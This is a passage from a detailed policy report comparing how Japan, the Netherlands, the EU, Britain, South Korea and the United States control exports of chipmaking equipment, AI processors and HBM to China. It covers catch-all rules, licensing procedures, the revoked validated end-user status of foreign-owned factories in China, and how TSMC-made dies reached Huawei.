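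The H800, which Nvidia slowed down for the Chinese market, reaches the same score but exchanges data at only about 400 gigabytes a second, so it might fall outside the Japanese entry. The American rules have not depended on connection speed since October 2023. This difference between the two countries' rules has limited effect while Japan makes few AI processors, but it could matter if a trading company or data-centre operator wanted to re-export foreign-made ones from Japan.

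### The catch-all reform and the changes of 2026

Japan changed its controls on unlisted goods on 9 October 2025. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, investigators found Japanese machine tools and electronic components in conventional weapons, according to METI's *Update on Japan’s Export Controls* (2025). The ministry responded by making exporters of certain goods, including machine tools, integrated circuits and inspection equipment, assess the risk of their use in conventional weapons. Exporters already had to do this for weapons of mass destruction.

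A Japanese company that wants to sell unlisted chips to an electronics firm in China, for example, now has to apply for a licence if it learns that the buyer will use them for conventional weapons. It also has to apply if the buyer's background gives reason for concern about such weapons, even if the order looks ordinary.

To help with these checks, METI publishes an End User List. The October 2025 edition names 835 organisations in 15 countries and regions, 87 more than before, and for the first time includes some because of conventional weapons. Exporters must apply for a licence before supplying a listed organisation unless the goods clearly won't contribute to weapons development, but METI's *Review of the End User List* (2025) stresses that the list is not an embargo. The American Entity List is stricter, since it can require a licence for nearly any American item, whatever its use.

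The reform also addresses diversion. Japan had exempted 27 trusted countries, known as Group A, from its catch-all controls. METI can now notify an exporter that a particular sale to one of them needs a licence, for example because it suspects the goods will be sent on to a country of concern. Group A includes the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands, but not Taiwan or Singapore.

The reform still does not give Japan an equivalent of the American control on advanced-node factories. A Chinese company that makes advanced AI processors for civilian customers would meet the conditions only if officials or the exporter had some indication of a link to weapons.

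The latest change to Japan's control list took effect on 14 February 2026. It added machines that make peptides, certain alloy powders, and modules containing field-programmable logic devices (chips that users can rewire electronically after manufacture), according to METI's *Cabinet Decision on the Cabinet Order* (2025). METI attributed the changes to agreements in the international regimes. Only the modules are closely related to computing hardware, and they are largely unrelated to the dispute over chipmaking equipment. Hamamoto's review, updated on 6 November 2026, lists no later additions.

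### What the matching numbers suggest

The Dutch and Japanese governments have never said how closely they coordinate their lists, but their technical specifications match in ways that are unlikely to be coincidental. The table gives the date each rule took effect.

| Specification | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion machines with an overlay of up to 2.4 nanometres | 7 September 2024 | 8 September 2024; no overlay condition before |
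| Certain metal-deposition machines whose source vessel works above 30°C, instead of 45°C | 7 September 2024 | 8 September 2024 |
| Void-free filling of gaps under 25 nanometres wide and at least as deep as they are wide | 1 September 2023 | 8 September 2024; a fixed depth of over 50 nanometres before |
| Cleaning machines that remove polymer residue and copper oxide in a vacuum before copper deposition | 1 April 2025 | 23 July 2023 |
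| Systems that find defects of 21 nanometres or smaller on 300-millimetre wafers | 1 April 2025 | 28 May 2025 |

The deposition entries in the first Dutch regulation were numbered d.12 and d.19, with nothing in between, which also suggests that officials picked them from a longer list.

The timing suggests that the Dutch and Japanese changes both originated in Washington. The United States issued new equipment controls on 2 December 2024. The Dutch government published its extension on 15 January 2025, and the Japanese government announced its proposals on 31 January. METI's *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（重要・新興品目等）* (2025) describes the Japanese changes as made "under international coordination" but does not name any partner.

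This pattern could reflect a standing agreement to update lists together, or two governments separately adapting American rules to their own industries, perhaps after bilateral talks. The delays and omissions suggest that any commitment left them considerable freedom. The Netherlands adopted the cleaning entry 20 months after Japan, and the NXT:1980i stayed off the Dutch list for a year after it could have been included.

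Matching lists also don't show what the governments agreed about licensing. They may have promised in January 2023 to refuse nearly all applications from advanced Chinese factories, or only to review them. This question matters more to Chinese buyers than which items are listed, and the published rules don't answer it.

### Why rules for all destinations fall hardest on China

Japan and the Netherlands require licences for allied buyers as well as Chinese ones. Japan's list-based controls normally require a licence for a listed item wherever it goes. Covering all destinations also means ministers don't have to name China, and it lets officials examine sales to third countries from which a machine might be re-exported.

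The difference comes from the licensing procedure. Japanese exporters can use a bulk licence, which covers many shipments, for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual permits. According to Hogan Lovells' *Japan’s New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*, companies can also apply for a "specific bulk licence" for China, but only for repeated sales to a customer they have a continuing relationship with.

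For example, a Japanese company might want to sell the same cleaning machine to five factories in Taiwan and five newly founded ones in China. A single general bulk licence can cover all the Taiwanese sales. The company has no continuing relationship with the Chinese buyers, so it has to apply separately for each of those five sales. For each application, METI can ask for the contract, drawings of the factory layout and a certificate of end use. Officials may refuse any of the applications, and even an approval can arrive too late for the customer to open its factory on schedule.

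CISTEC welcomed this arrangement because it would avoid supply problems among friendly chipmaking countries. The Netherlands gets a similar result by different means. Sales within the EU need no licence, and officials judge other exports by the end user and likely use. An application to supply a TSMC factory in Taiwan raises few of the concerns about Chinese military use that the regulation was written to address, unlike an application for an advanced factory in China.

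China is also the largest market for chipmaking equipment outside the group that Japan favours, so even if officials treated every application alike, many of those that required close examination would concern Chinese customers.

### The three sets of rules compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. The Dutch column includes entries that have moved to the EU list.

| | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
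|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion lithography | Overlay up to 2.40 nanometres | Overlay up to 2.4 nanometres | Overlay up to 2.40 nanometres |
| Deposition | Specified types; seven added in April 2025 | Specified types; 11 in 2023, more in May 2025 | Specified types; more in December 2024 |
| Etching | Certain dry-etching machines, on the EU list | Three types in 2023, more in May 2025 | Specified types; more in December 2024 |
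| Cleaning and annealing | Two types of cleaning machine; no annealing entry in the Dutch regulation | Specified types of both | Specified types of both |
| Inspection and measurement | Specified types since April 2025 | One type in 2023, more in May 2025 | Specified types; more in December 2024 |
| Parts | Specially designed parts for listed production machines, but not for the inspection tools on the Dutch list | Parts that METI's specifications cover | Specially designed parts for many listed machines; also unlisted parts for advanced-node factories and toolmakers in China |
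| Countries | All outside the EU | All, with easier procedures for 42 | For most listed advanced machines: China, Macau and countries under a US arms embargo |
| Licensing policy | Case by case | Case by case, with bulk licences for some exporters | Generally a presumption of denial for Chinese companies; case by case for many foreign-owned factories in China |
| Unlisted equipment | Licence if linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses | Licence if linked to weapons of mass destruction or, under wider rules since October 2025, conventional weapons | Licence for any item under US jurisdiction going to an advanced-node factory in China |
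| Shipment onward from the first buyer | Officials can attach conditions to the licence | Generally no further Japanese licence | May need a further US licence |

The American, Dutch and Japanese control lists have become similar, especially for immersion lithography. The rules differ more for equipment that no list covers. If an advanced Chinese memory factory orders an unlisted deposition machine, an American supplier needs a licence because of what the factory makes. A Dutch or Japanese supplier can usually ship a comparable machine without one, provided the supplier has no reason to suspect a weapons link and the machine does not fall under US jurisdiction.

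CISTEC defended Japan's choice of a published list in 2023 on practical grounds. A company can compare its product with the listed specification and know whether it needs a licence. Under an American-style end-use control, it has to find out what the customer's factory produces, which can be difficult if one site makes both older and advanced chips. But a list covers only what officials thought of when they wrote it, and a toolmaker can sometimes avoid its controls by adjusting a product's specification.

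Japan's rules also reach less far over people and goods abroad. Hogan Lovells notes that Japanese citizens living abroad can work in another country's chip industry without Japanese permission, while the United States restricts what Americans may do for advanced Chinese factories wherever they live. Once a machine has left Japan under a licence, its owner can generally re-export it without applying to METI again, although the ministry may ask the original exporter to report the transfer.

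## What can the European Union do as a bloc, and what do its other members and Britain do?

The EU keeps a common control list, but national governments issue the licences, check shipments and punish violations. They can also control items that the common list leaves out. When part of the Dutch control list moved to the common list in November 2025, it became binding on exporters in all 27 member states. The Dutch government still decides ASML's licence applications.

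### Who decides what

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, known as the Dual-Use Regulation, has governed these controls since September 2021. Its Annex I is the common control list of more than 1,800 items. To export one of them from the EU, a company normally applies to the authorities of the country where it is established. Officials there consider the intended use, the risk of diversion and their own country's foreign and security policy. A licence they issue is valid throughout the EU.

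Other member states have some influence over the decision:

- If the goods are in another member state, officials there usually have 10 working days to object, and their objection is binding. If ASML asked the Dutch government for a licence to send China spare optics from a warehouse in Germany, German officials could stop the sale.
- A government that believes an export might harm its essential security interests can ask the licensing country to refuse it. The two governments then consult, but the licensing country decides.
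- Before approving a sale, officials must check whether another member state has refused an essentially identical one. They can still approve it, but must explain why to the other governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive.

The check on earlier refusals discourages governments from undercutting each other. If Dutch officials refuse to let a company supply a deposition machine to a Chinese factory, and the factory then orders a similar machine from a German company, German officials have to ask the Dutch whether they consider the two sales essentially identical. Germany can still issue the licence if the Dutch say yes.

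EU member states rarely refuse applications to export dual-use goods. They authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use trade in 2024 and refused 487 applications worth about €0.2 billion, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026). Companies may not apply when they expect a refusal, so the figures probably understate the effect of the controls. China was the largest destination for individual licences, at €9.6 billion, but the main report breaks down goods and destinations separately, so it doesn't show how much of this was chipmaking equipment.

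Each country also sets its own penalties, which the regulation requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". Member states reported 270 infringements in 2024, up from 192 the year before, and imposed 144 penalties or fines.

The Commission's own powers are narrower. It updates Annex I and can change which countries exporters may supply under the EU's general authorisations, which replace individual licences for low-risk trade. The most widely used authorisation covers ten destinations, including the United States, Japan and Britain, but not South Korea or Taiwan. The Commission removed Russia from the general authorisations in 2022.

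### How one country's list can reach exporters in another

The Dutch controls are based on Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, which lets a member state require a licence for an unlisted item or ban its export. Article 10 lets other member states act on that state's listing. In *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to enter into force*, the law firm Steptoe describes Article 10 as completely new.

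For example, suppose a dealer in Germany owns a used ASML NXT:1980i and wants to sell it to a Chinese chipmaker. That model is on the Dutch list but not on the EU one. If German law doesn't cover the machine either, the two articles work as follows:

1. The Dutch government puts the machine on its national list under Article 9. It sends the description and its reasons to the Commission and the other member states.
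2. The Commission publishes the description in a compilation of national lists.
3. German officials learn about the planned sale. They inform the dealer that the machine is, or may be, intended for a use that threatens public security.
4. The dealer now needs a German licence. If German officials refuse it, they inform the Commission and the other governments.

The Dutch listing alone therefore doesn't oblige the German dealer to apply for an export licence. Article 10, much like an end-use control, depends on German officials finding out about the sale in time. The dealer might still need an American licence if the machine were meant for advanced chips, because the machine isn't on Germany's own control list.

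Article 11 offers some protection against companies sending goods through a more lenient member state. A government can require a licence for a transfer within the EU if the exporter or the authorities know that the item will leave the EU unprocessed and that exporting it directly would need a licence. Governments don't have to use this power, and it doesn't help if the first seller doesn't know where the item will end up.

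At least eight member states have used Article 9 to control exports of emerging technologies, a category that includes chips and quantum computers. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden. Denmark also had a national list until 2026.

Governments could use Article 10 only after the Commission published its first compilation on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). They can now report its use through the Commission's computer system. However, the 2024 licensing figures group all unlisted items together, so they don't show whether or how often governments have used Article 10 for chip technology.

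### The national lists

The EU's first compilation of national export controls included Dutch controls on chipmaking machines and Spanish controls on quantum computing, industrial 3D printing and other emerging technologies, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists*. France added controls on quantum computers and on equipment for designing, making and testing advanced chips through a ministerial order of 2 February 2024. Germany and Italy introduced similar lists in mid-2024.

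These governments mostly tried to control the same technologies, but Hogan Lovells notes that their lists may differ in language, legal form and coverage. A company with factories in France and Italy therefore had to compare two sets of specifications.

The EU's 2025 update to its common control list made many national entries redundant. Denmark withdrew its national list in March 2026 and aligned its controls with the common list, according to Global Sanctions' *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list* (2026). Other national lists remain, and the Commission published a new compilation of them in July 2026. These national controls apply to exports to every destination outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

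### The 2025 update of the common list

Article 17 limits what the Commission can add to Annex I by tying the list to commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international control regimes. Russian vetoes were holding up new controls in those regimes.

On 23 May 2025, member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). The Commission treated these commitments as a sufficient basis under Article 17, even though Wassenaar had not adopted the controls.

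The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, less than six months after the governments made their commitments. A change through Wassenaar can take up to three years. But the method seems to need all 27 governments to agree, so any of them could have stopped it.

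The new controls have numbers in a "500 series", which distinguishes them from those agreed in the regimes. The main ones for chips and quantum technology are:

| Item | What the control covers |
|---|---|
| AI processors | Chips with a total processing performance of 6,000 or more, and computers that contain them |
| DUV immersion machines | Models with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less |
| Dry-etching machines | Two types, including machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon |
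| Deposition machines | Specified machines that add metals, insulating layers or crystalline silicon |
| EUV accessories | Certain masks, which carry the circuit pattern, and the pellicles that protect them |
| Chip-imaging equipment | Certain electron microscopes, and software that reconstructs a chip's layout from their images |
| Gate-all-around transistors | Know-how for developing or producing chips with this newest transistor design |
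| Quantum technology | Quantum computers, chips that work close to absolute zero, and cooling systems |

The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows no new entry for HBM.

The EU's entry for AI processors is wider than Japan's in one respect, because it has no condition on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's H800, which the Japanese control might not cover, therefore needs a licence to leave the EU. As in Japan, the entry matters mainly for re-exports of foreign-made chips.

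The EU threshold of 6,000 is higher than the main American one of 4,800. Nvidia's older A100 falls between the two. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 312 × 16, or 4,992.

A technical note in the EU list gives two examples of chips that would reach the threshold of 6,000, but the second is wrong. A chip that performs 750 trillion operations a second at 8 bits does reach 6,000, while one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits reaches only 4,800. The drafters probably started from the American text and forgot to change one of the numbers. The A100 would meet the faulty example but not the threshold, which officials would presumably apply.

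### Germany's optics and lasers

German companies make parts of ASML's machines that would be very hard to replace. Glass absorbs EUV light, so an EUV machine has to guide the light with mirrors in a vacuum. Zeiss makes those mirrors, as well as the lenses for ASML's DUV machines. Trumpf makes the lasers that turn droplets of tin into a hot plasma, which gives off the EUV light. A Chinese company trying to build its own EUV machine would need equivalent mirrors and lasers.

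The common list's entries for chipmaking equipment also cover "specially designed components and accessories". Zeiss should therefore need a German licence to send China a mirror it designed for an EUV machine, or the know-how for producing that mirror. Zeiss can generally ship the mirror to ASML in the Netherlands without a licence, and the Dutch government then decides whether the finished machine may leave the EU.

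It is less clear whether the controls cover parts with several uses. Trumpf also makes lasers for cutting metal, and the chipmaking entry wouldn't cover an ordinary industrial laser, though the list has a separate category for powerful lasers. The EU entry also doesn't cover a lens designed only for the NXT:1980i, because it doesn't cover the machine itself. If a lens fits both that model and a newer one, officials would have to decide what Zeiss specially designed it for.

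Exporters can't avoid the rules simply by putting a controlled part inside an uncontrolled product. Under the list's general notes, officials should consider whether the part is the product's principal element and whether the buyer could feasibly remove it. A test bench built around an EUV mirror might therefore need a licence.

Germany can influence what China receives by deciding whether to allow direct exports of German components and by raising objections with the Dutch government about complete machines. Those objections are binding only if the goods are in Germany, so the Netherlands makes the final decision on most ASML machines.

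### Britain

Britain has written its own control list since leaving the EU. It introduced national controls on quantum computers, chip technology and other emerging technologies on 1 April 2024.

British ministers followed the EU's 2025 update by putting regulations before Parliament on 17 November 2025, two days after the EU list took effect, according to Mondaq's *European Commission revises dual-use list*. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* gave 16 December as their start date. Britain can change its list without the agreement of 27 governments, but British companies benefit if the list matches that of the EU, their largest neighbouring market.

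Northern Ireland is an exception. The EU regulation applies there directly under the post-Brexit arrangements, as the British government's Export Control Joint Unit explains in *New dual-use regulation EU 2021/821* (2021), but British officials decide the licences. For exports from Northern Ireland, these officials can see when EU members have refused essentially identical sales, and consult the governments concerned. A company in Belfast therefore applies to the same authority as one in Manchester, but follows the EU list instead of the British one.

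### The 2024 white paper and the current evaluation

In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper on export controls with four main proposals:

- put items on the common list when the international regimes are unable to agree on them
- set up a forum where senior officials could coordinate policy
- coordinate new national control lists better
- evaluate the Dual-Use Regulation earlier than planned

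None of these would let the Commission decide licences. A public consultation on the white paper received only 23 replies.

The 2025 update put the first proposal into practice. In April 2025 the Commission also issued a recommendation on national lists, which invites governments to share drafts and receive comments before adopting them, according to the Commission's *EU bolsters economic security* (2025). The member states' foreign ministers had approved the recommendation's annex, the Council of the EU's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025). The recommendation isn't binding, so a government can still adopt a list without consulting anyone.

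The Commission had hoped to begin the evaluation in early 2025 but launched it in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). A 12-week public consultation followed and was due to close on 15 October. The Commission wanted to know whether the regulation still works, and said changes might be needed to address new security threats and reduce the burden on companies, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). The evaluation may lead to a proposal for new legislation, but it doesn't itself change the division of powers.

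The Commission also wants to keep its power to update the list. That power initially ran until September 2026 and renews automatically for five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before it expires. In July 2026, after the deadline for objections had passed, the European Commission's *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026) cited a "clear need" for the extension.

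### Should more power move to Brussels?

The economic argument for more central control is that differences between national lists recreate the coordination problem inside the EU. A common list removes those differences, but one government could still approve sales that another would refuse, so supporters of uniform rules have reason to want common licensing standards too. The regulation cites distortions of competition as a reason to harmonise licensing conditions where appropriate.

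Central control could also change how China retaliates. China can press the Dutch government to lift a control the Netherlands imposed alone, but the Dutch government can't remove a machine from the EU list by itself, so pressure on one country achieves less. However, countries that don't make chipmaking equipment might then face retaliation too. They already share this risk to some extent. When the Dutch government intervened at the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia in 2025, China's response disrupted supplies to carmakers across Europe.

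The need for unanimity weakens the argument about retaliation. China would find it harder to get an existing control lifted, but it could try to block a new one by persuading any one of the 27 governments to withhold its commitment. Majority voting would solve this problem, but governments would have to accept that others could outvote them on a security question.

Opponents of central control point to the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". National intelligence services also hold much of the information about Chinese buyers and may not want to share it with 26 other governments and the Commission. A government that licenses a machine has to answer to its own voters if the buyer later uses it for weapons.

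The legal position is less one-sided than the treaty quotation suggests. Trade policy is an EU power, and the Dual-Use Regulation is based on it. In a 1995 ruling on a German company's exports to Libya, the EU's Court of Justice held that an export restriction remains part of trade policy even if its purpose is security. It also accepted that EU trade rules can allow national restrictions on security grounds. Article 9 of the regulation allows such restrictions today, so EU legislators could probably narrow that permission, though not without a dispute over how much control national governments must keep.

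Experience since 2023 gives governments a practical reason to keep Article 9. The EU as a whole began to control ASML's newer immersion machines more than 26 months after the Netherlands did. If the Commission alone had been able to add items, ASML might have been able to ship those machines to China without a European licence for most of that time.

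## How do South Korea and Taiwan take part?

South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC makes most advanced AI processors in Taiwan. These companies all rely on American equipment and software, so the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) brings many of their exports under US jurisdiction, whatever their own governments decide. South Korean and Taiwanese companies have mostly followed American rules directly, and their governments have added similar controls afterwards, whereas the Netherlands and Japan have changed what their companies can sell mainly through national control lists.

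In May 2020, the US extended its restrictions on Huawei to foreign chipmakers that use US equipment, according to TrendForce's *Taiwan Adds Huawei and SMIC to Export Control List* (2025). Taiwan's TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, one of its major customers, that September. The Taiwanese government didn't add Huawei to its own control list until June 2025.

### South Korea's list of strategic items

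South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence to export "strategic items", which include dual-use goods and weapons. It also covers unlisted goods that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The same rules apply to software, blueprints and technical data that a company sends electronically, as the law firm Yoon & Yang explains in *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). The trade ministry publishes the list of strategic items in a notice that it can amend without new legislation.

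South Korea has used its powers over unlisted goods much more widely against Russia than against China. The number of items that need a catch-all licence for Russia rose from 57 in 2022 to 1,402 in 2026. A South Korean company may therefore need a licence to send an ordinary industrial component to Russia, but can usually send the same component to China without one unless it has reason to suspect a weapons link.

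For chips, South Korea's trade ministry has mainly extended the list of strategic items. In August 2024, an amendment to the Foreign Trade Act took effect, allowing the ministry to draw on cooperation outside the established international regimes. In December 2024, the ministry proposed adding 21 advanced technologies and items to the list, including quantum computers and industrial 3D printing, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export controls on 21 advanced technologies and items including quantum computers*.

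On 13 July 2026 the ministry proposed further amendments, which the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee summarises in *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026). South Korea's existing entry covers a processor only if it has a total processing performance of at least 6,000 and exchanges at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips. The most important amendment for AI chips would remove the data-exchange condition, leaving only the performance threshold.

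South Korea's existing thresholds match Japan's. The proposed threshold matches the EU's, so it would also cover Nvidia's slowed-down H800. The ministry also proposed renumbering its chip entries in a "500 series", as the EU did in 2025.

The amendments would also add several kinds of chipmaking equipment:

- machines that grow crystalline silicon or silicon-germanium on a wafer
- lithography machines that the existing entry leaves out, probably including some DUV immersion models
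- EUV pellicles
- eight types of deposition equipment, including the gap-filling machines that the Netherlands and Japan already control

South Korea has no maker of lithography machines to rival ASML or Nikon, but the lithography entry could still matter if a chipmaker wanted to sell a used machine to China.

The ministry also proposes to move exporters' duties after licensing into the notice itself. Exporters already accept these duties by signing an undertaking to check who their customers are. If an exporter came to doubt a buyer's identity or intended use, it would have to stop shipments and consult licensing officials, even if the sale had already gone through. It would also have to consult them before allowing a customer to resell or re-export a strategic item. BKL expects little change in exporters' daily work, since the obligations stay largely the same.

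The ministry planned for the amendments to take effect on 1 September 2026, after a public consultation that ended on 12 August. It is unconfirmed whether they took effect on that date.

The South Korean government could gain more say over exports of its companies' chipmaking machines by adopting controls equivalent to American ones. South Korea is not among the countries that American officials exempted from the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment in December 2024. But for some types of machine, the Bureau of Industry and Security waives its licence requirement when the exporter's country has equivalent controls. South Korea could therefore take over some licensing decisions one item at a time, much as the Dutch government did with ASML's NXT:1980i. The waiver doesn't remove the separate American restrictions on named Chinese companies.

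South Korean law is less clear about the remote use of computing power. Kim points out in *Redefining National Security Governance through Access and Compute* that the law deals mainly with providing, transmitting or teaching technology, and doesn't explicitly cover someone who logs in to a data centre and runs calculations there. Kim compares an organisation that uses 100 Nvidia H100 processors for two days with one that uses them almost daily for six months. The hardware is the same, but the second organisation can repeatedly train large models. Kim proposes that South Korea and the United States consider limits on cumulative computing use, but acknowledges that data, engineering skill and model design also determine what a user can achieve.

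### How American rules govern sales of HBM

The American control on HBM is based on memory bandwidth density, which is the amount of data a memory stack can move each second divided by its area. Exports need a licence above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, which entered production in 2022, moves about 819 gigabytes a second. If it covers 110 square millimetres, its density is about 7.4. All HBM in production when the US government announced the rule in December 2024 exceeded the threshold, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Minimizing Impact on Korean Companies from US HBM Export Controls*.

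Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their HBM in South Korea, but they use American tools, so the FDPR applies. To sell HBM stacks to a Chinese designer of AI processors, SK Hynix needs a US licence, and applications generally face a presumption of denial. A licence exception allows some sales involving American or certain allied-owned companies in China, as the law firm Thompson Hine notes. Huawei would not qualify, but a foreign-owned packaging plant might.

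The HBM entry also excludes memory already packaged with a processor. Officials judge the finished product under the rules for AI chips instead. When American officials approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, they also allow the HBM inside it to go there. A South Korean company may therefore be able to supply Chinese customers through Nvidia even though it can't sell them the same kind of memory directly.

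The exclusion could also create a loophole. A company might package HBM with a much weaker processor that needs no licence, and the buyer could try to remove the memory and use it elsewhere. Removing it without damage would be difficult, but Chinese companies have few other sources of advanced HBM.

South Korean officials responded to the American rule by helping companies comply. The trade ministry said that HBM producers might feel some effect but could reduce it by "switching to export methods permitted under future U.S. regulations". It opened consultation desks and said it had held close talks with the US government before the announcement. It expected little effect on South Korean toolmakers because only a few of them made equipment the rule covered.

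South Korea has less scope to replace American licensing with its own for HBM than for chipmaking equipment, because the December 2024 country exemptions from the FDPR cover only equipment. Even if South Korea put HBM on its own control list and refused all sales to China, its companies would still fall under the American rule. BKL's summary of the July 2026 proposals mentions no new HBM entry. A national control would let South Korean officials stop shipments under their own law, but most sales would then need a South Korean licence as well as an American one.

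### Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix also need American permission to equip their own factories in China. These plants make ordinary DRAM and NAND flash, the storage memory that keeps data when the power is off. The regional economic monitor AMRO gives estimates of their importance, based on industry reports, in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026):

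| Plant | Product | Estimated share of the company's worldwide output of that product |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 30–40 per cent |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 35–40 per cent |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 35–37 per cent |

SK Hynix agreed to buy the Dalian factory from Intel for $9 billion in 2020. It took control shortly before the United States restricted exports of equipment to advanced factories in China in October 2022. American officials at first exempted foreign-owned plants from the restrictions. In 2023 they made the exemption for the South Korean plants more lasting by widening the plants' status as "validated end-users".

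A supplier can ship approved items to a validated end-user without applying for a licence each time. American officials created the programme in 2007, and a committee that includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decides who qualifies. From October 2023, Samsung could receive everything under US export jurisdiction that it needed to make NAND, and SK Hynix everything it needed to make DRAM. The authorisations excluded EUV equipment and its specially designed parts, software and technology. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies* reports that American officials wanted to let the companies' Chinese plants continue operating.

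In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would end this status. Its main public argument was that the status was unfair to American companies, because no American-owned factory in China had it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the three South Korean-owned companies from the programme, effective 31 December 2025. TSMC's factory in Nanjing lost its status on the same date, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

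The bureau also announced that it intended to grant companies licences to operate their existing factories, but not to expand capacity or upgrade technology (*Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs*, 2025).

The distinction between maintaining a factory and upgrading it can be hard to apply. If an etching machine in Xi'an wears out and its model is no longer sold, Samsung may have to replace it with a newer model that works faster or makes finer structures, which would also upgrade the factory. Memory makers also regularly improve their processes to lower the cost of each chip, so a factory that can only replace what it already has gradually becomes less competitive.

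The bureau expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year. It avoided some of that work by introducing annual licences. Business Recorder's *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025) reported on 30 December 2025, a day before the old status ended, that Samsung and SK Hynix had received approval for 2026. TSMC also received an annual licence for Nanjing, which allowed its suppliers to ship controlled items without individual licences, according to a company statement quoted in Cao's *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China* (2025).

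The annual licences are more restrictive than the status they replaced. They cover certain equipment and technology, limit quantities, and have to be renewed every year, although factories plan their investments over several years. AMRO argues that the uncertainty discourages long-term investment. But Wang (2026) reported in August, in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasing equipment spending at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027. The companies may have wanted to install machines while they still could, or to use equipment from suppliers outside US jurisdiction.

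### The Dalian expansion and approvals for 2027

In 2026, SK Hynix tested the American policy on expansion by applying to fill empty clean-room space in Dalian with American machines. In return, its American subsidiary Solidigm planned to invest about $45 billion in two NAND factories in Marcy, New York. The company argued that larger output in China would help pay for the American plants.

Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials at first seemed enthusiastic about the American investment, but Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, maintained that the United States didn't want more American tools going to China to expand or upgrade production. The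 company would also have needed a Treasury Department waiver from restrictions on American investment in China, and Treasury officials preferred to wait for Commerce to decide.

The Commerce Department had not formally refused the licences when Solidigm dropped its New York plan in early December. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration for failing to "clear a path" for the investment. But a person familiar with the decision said a slowdown in the NAND market also contributed, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). NAND prices fell across all product lines in November. The licence delay alone may therefore not have been enough to end the plan, although Solidigm had made the American factories conditional on approval for Dalian.

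Samsung and SK Hynix also need new approvals to keep supplying their existing plants in 2027. American officials had reportedly not issued these by 9 December 2026 (권서아, 2026, *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민*). If the annual licences expire without replacements, suppliers will presumably have to seek permission for each shipment.

The annual US defence bill would give Samsung and SK Hynix only partial protection. The negotiated text, released by congressional leaders on 8 December, includes the MATCH Act's new restrictions on chipmaking equipment. *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍채완, 2026) reports that the text exempts factories that already exist when the bill becomes law, if the owner's headquarters and ultimate parent company are outside China and other countries of concern. Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China should qualify, but the exemption applies only to the new restrictions,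 so both companies would still need annual approvals under the existing rules. The House and Senate still had to vote on the text, and the president had to sign it.

### How chips made by TSMC reached Huawei

TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, but in October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip that TSMC had made. TechInsights told TSMC, which notified the US and Taiwanese governments.

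Reuters reported that the chip matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that was not on the US Entity List at the time. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo, which denied having any business relationship with Huawei. Apparently, a company with no restriction against it had ordered chips from TSMC, and the chips then went into a restricted company's product.

In March 2025, the think tank CSIS reported that government sources had told it TSMC made more than 2 million dies for the Ascend 910B and that Huawei had obtained all of them. A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies, so 2 million would make up to 1 million processors, before losses in packaging. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the RAND Corporation, gave Reuters a higher estimate of nearly 3 million dies, though neither figure comes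 from TSMC.

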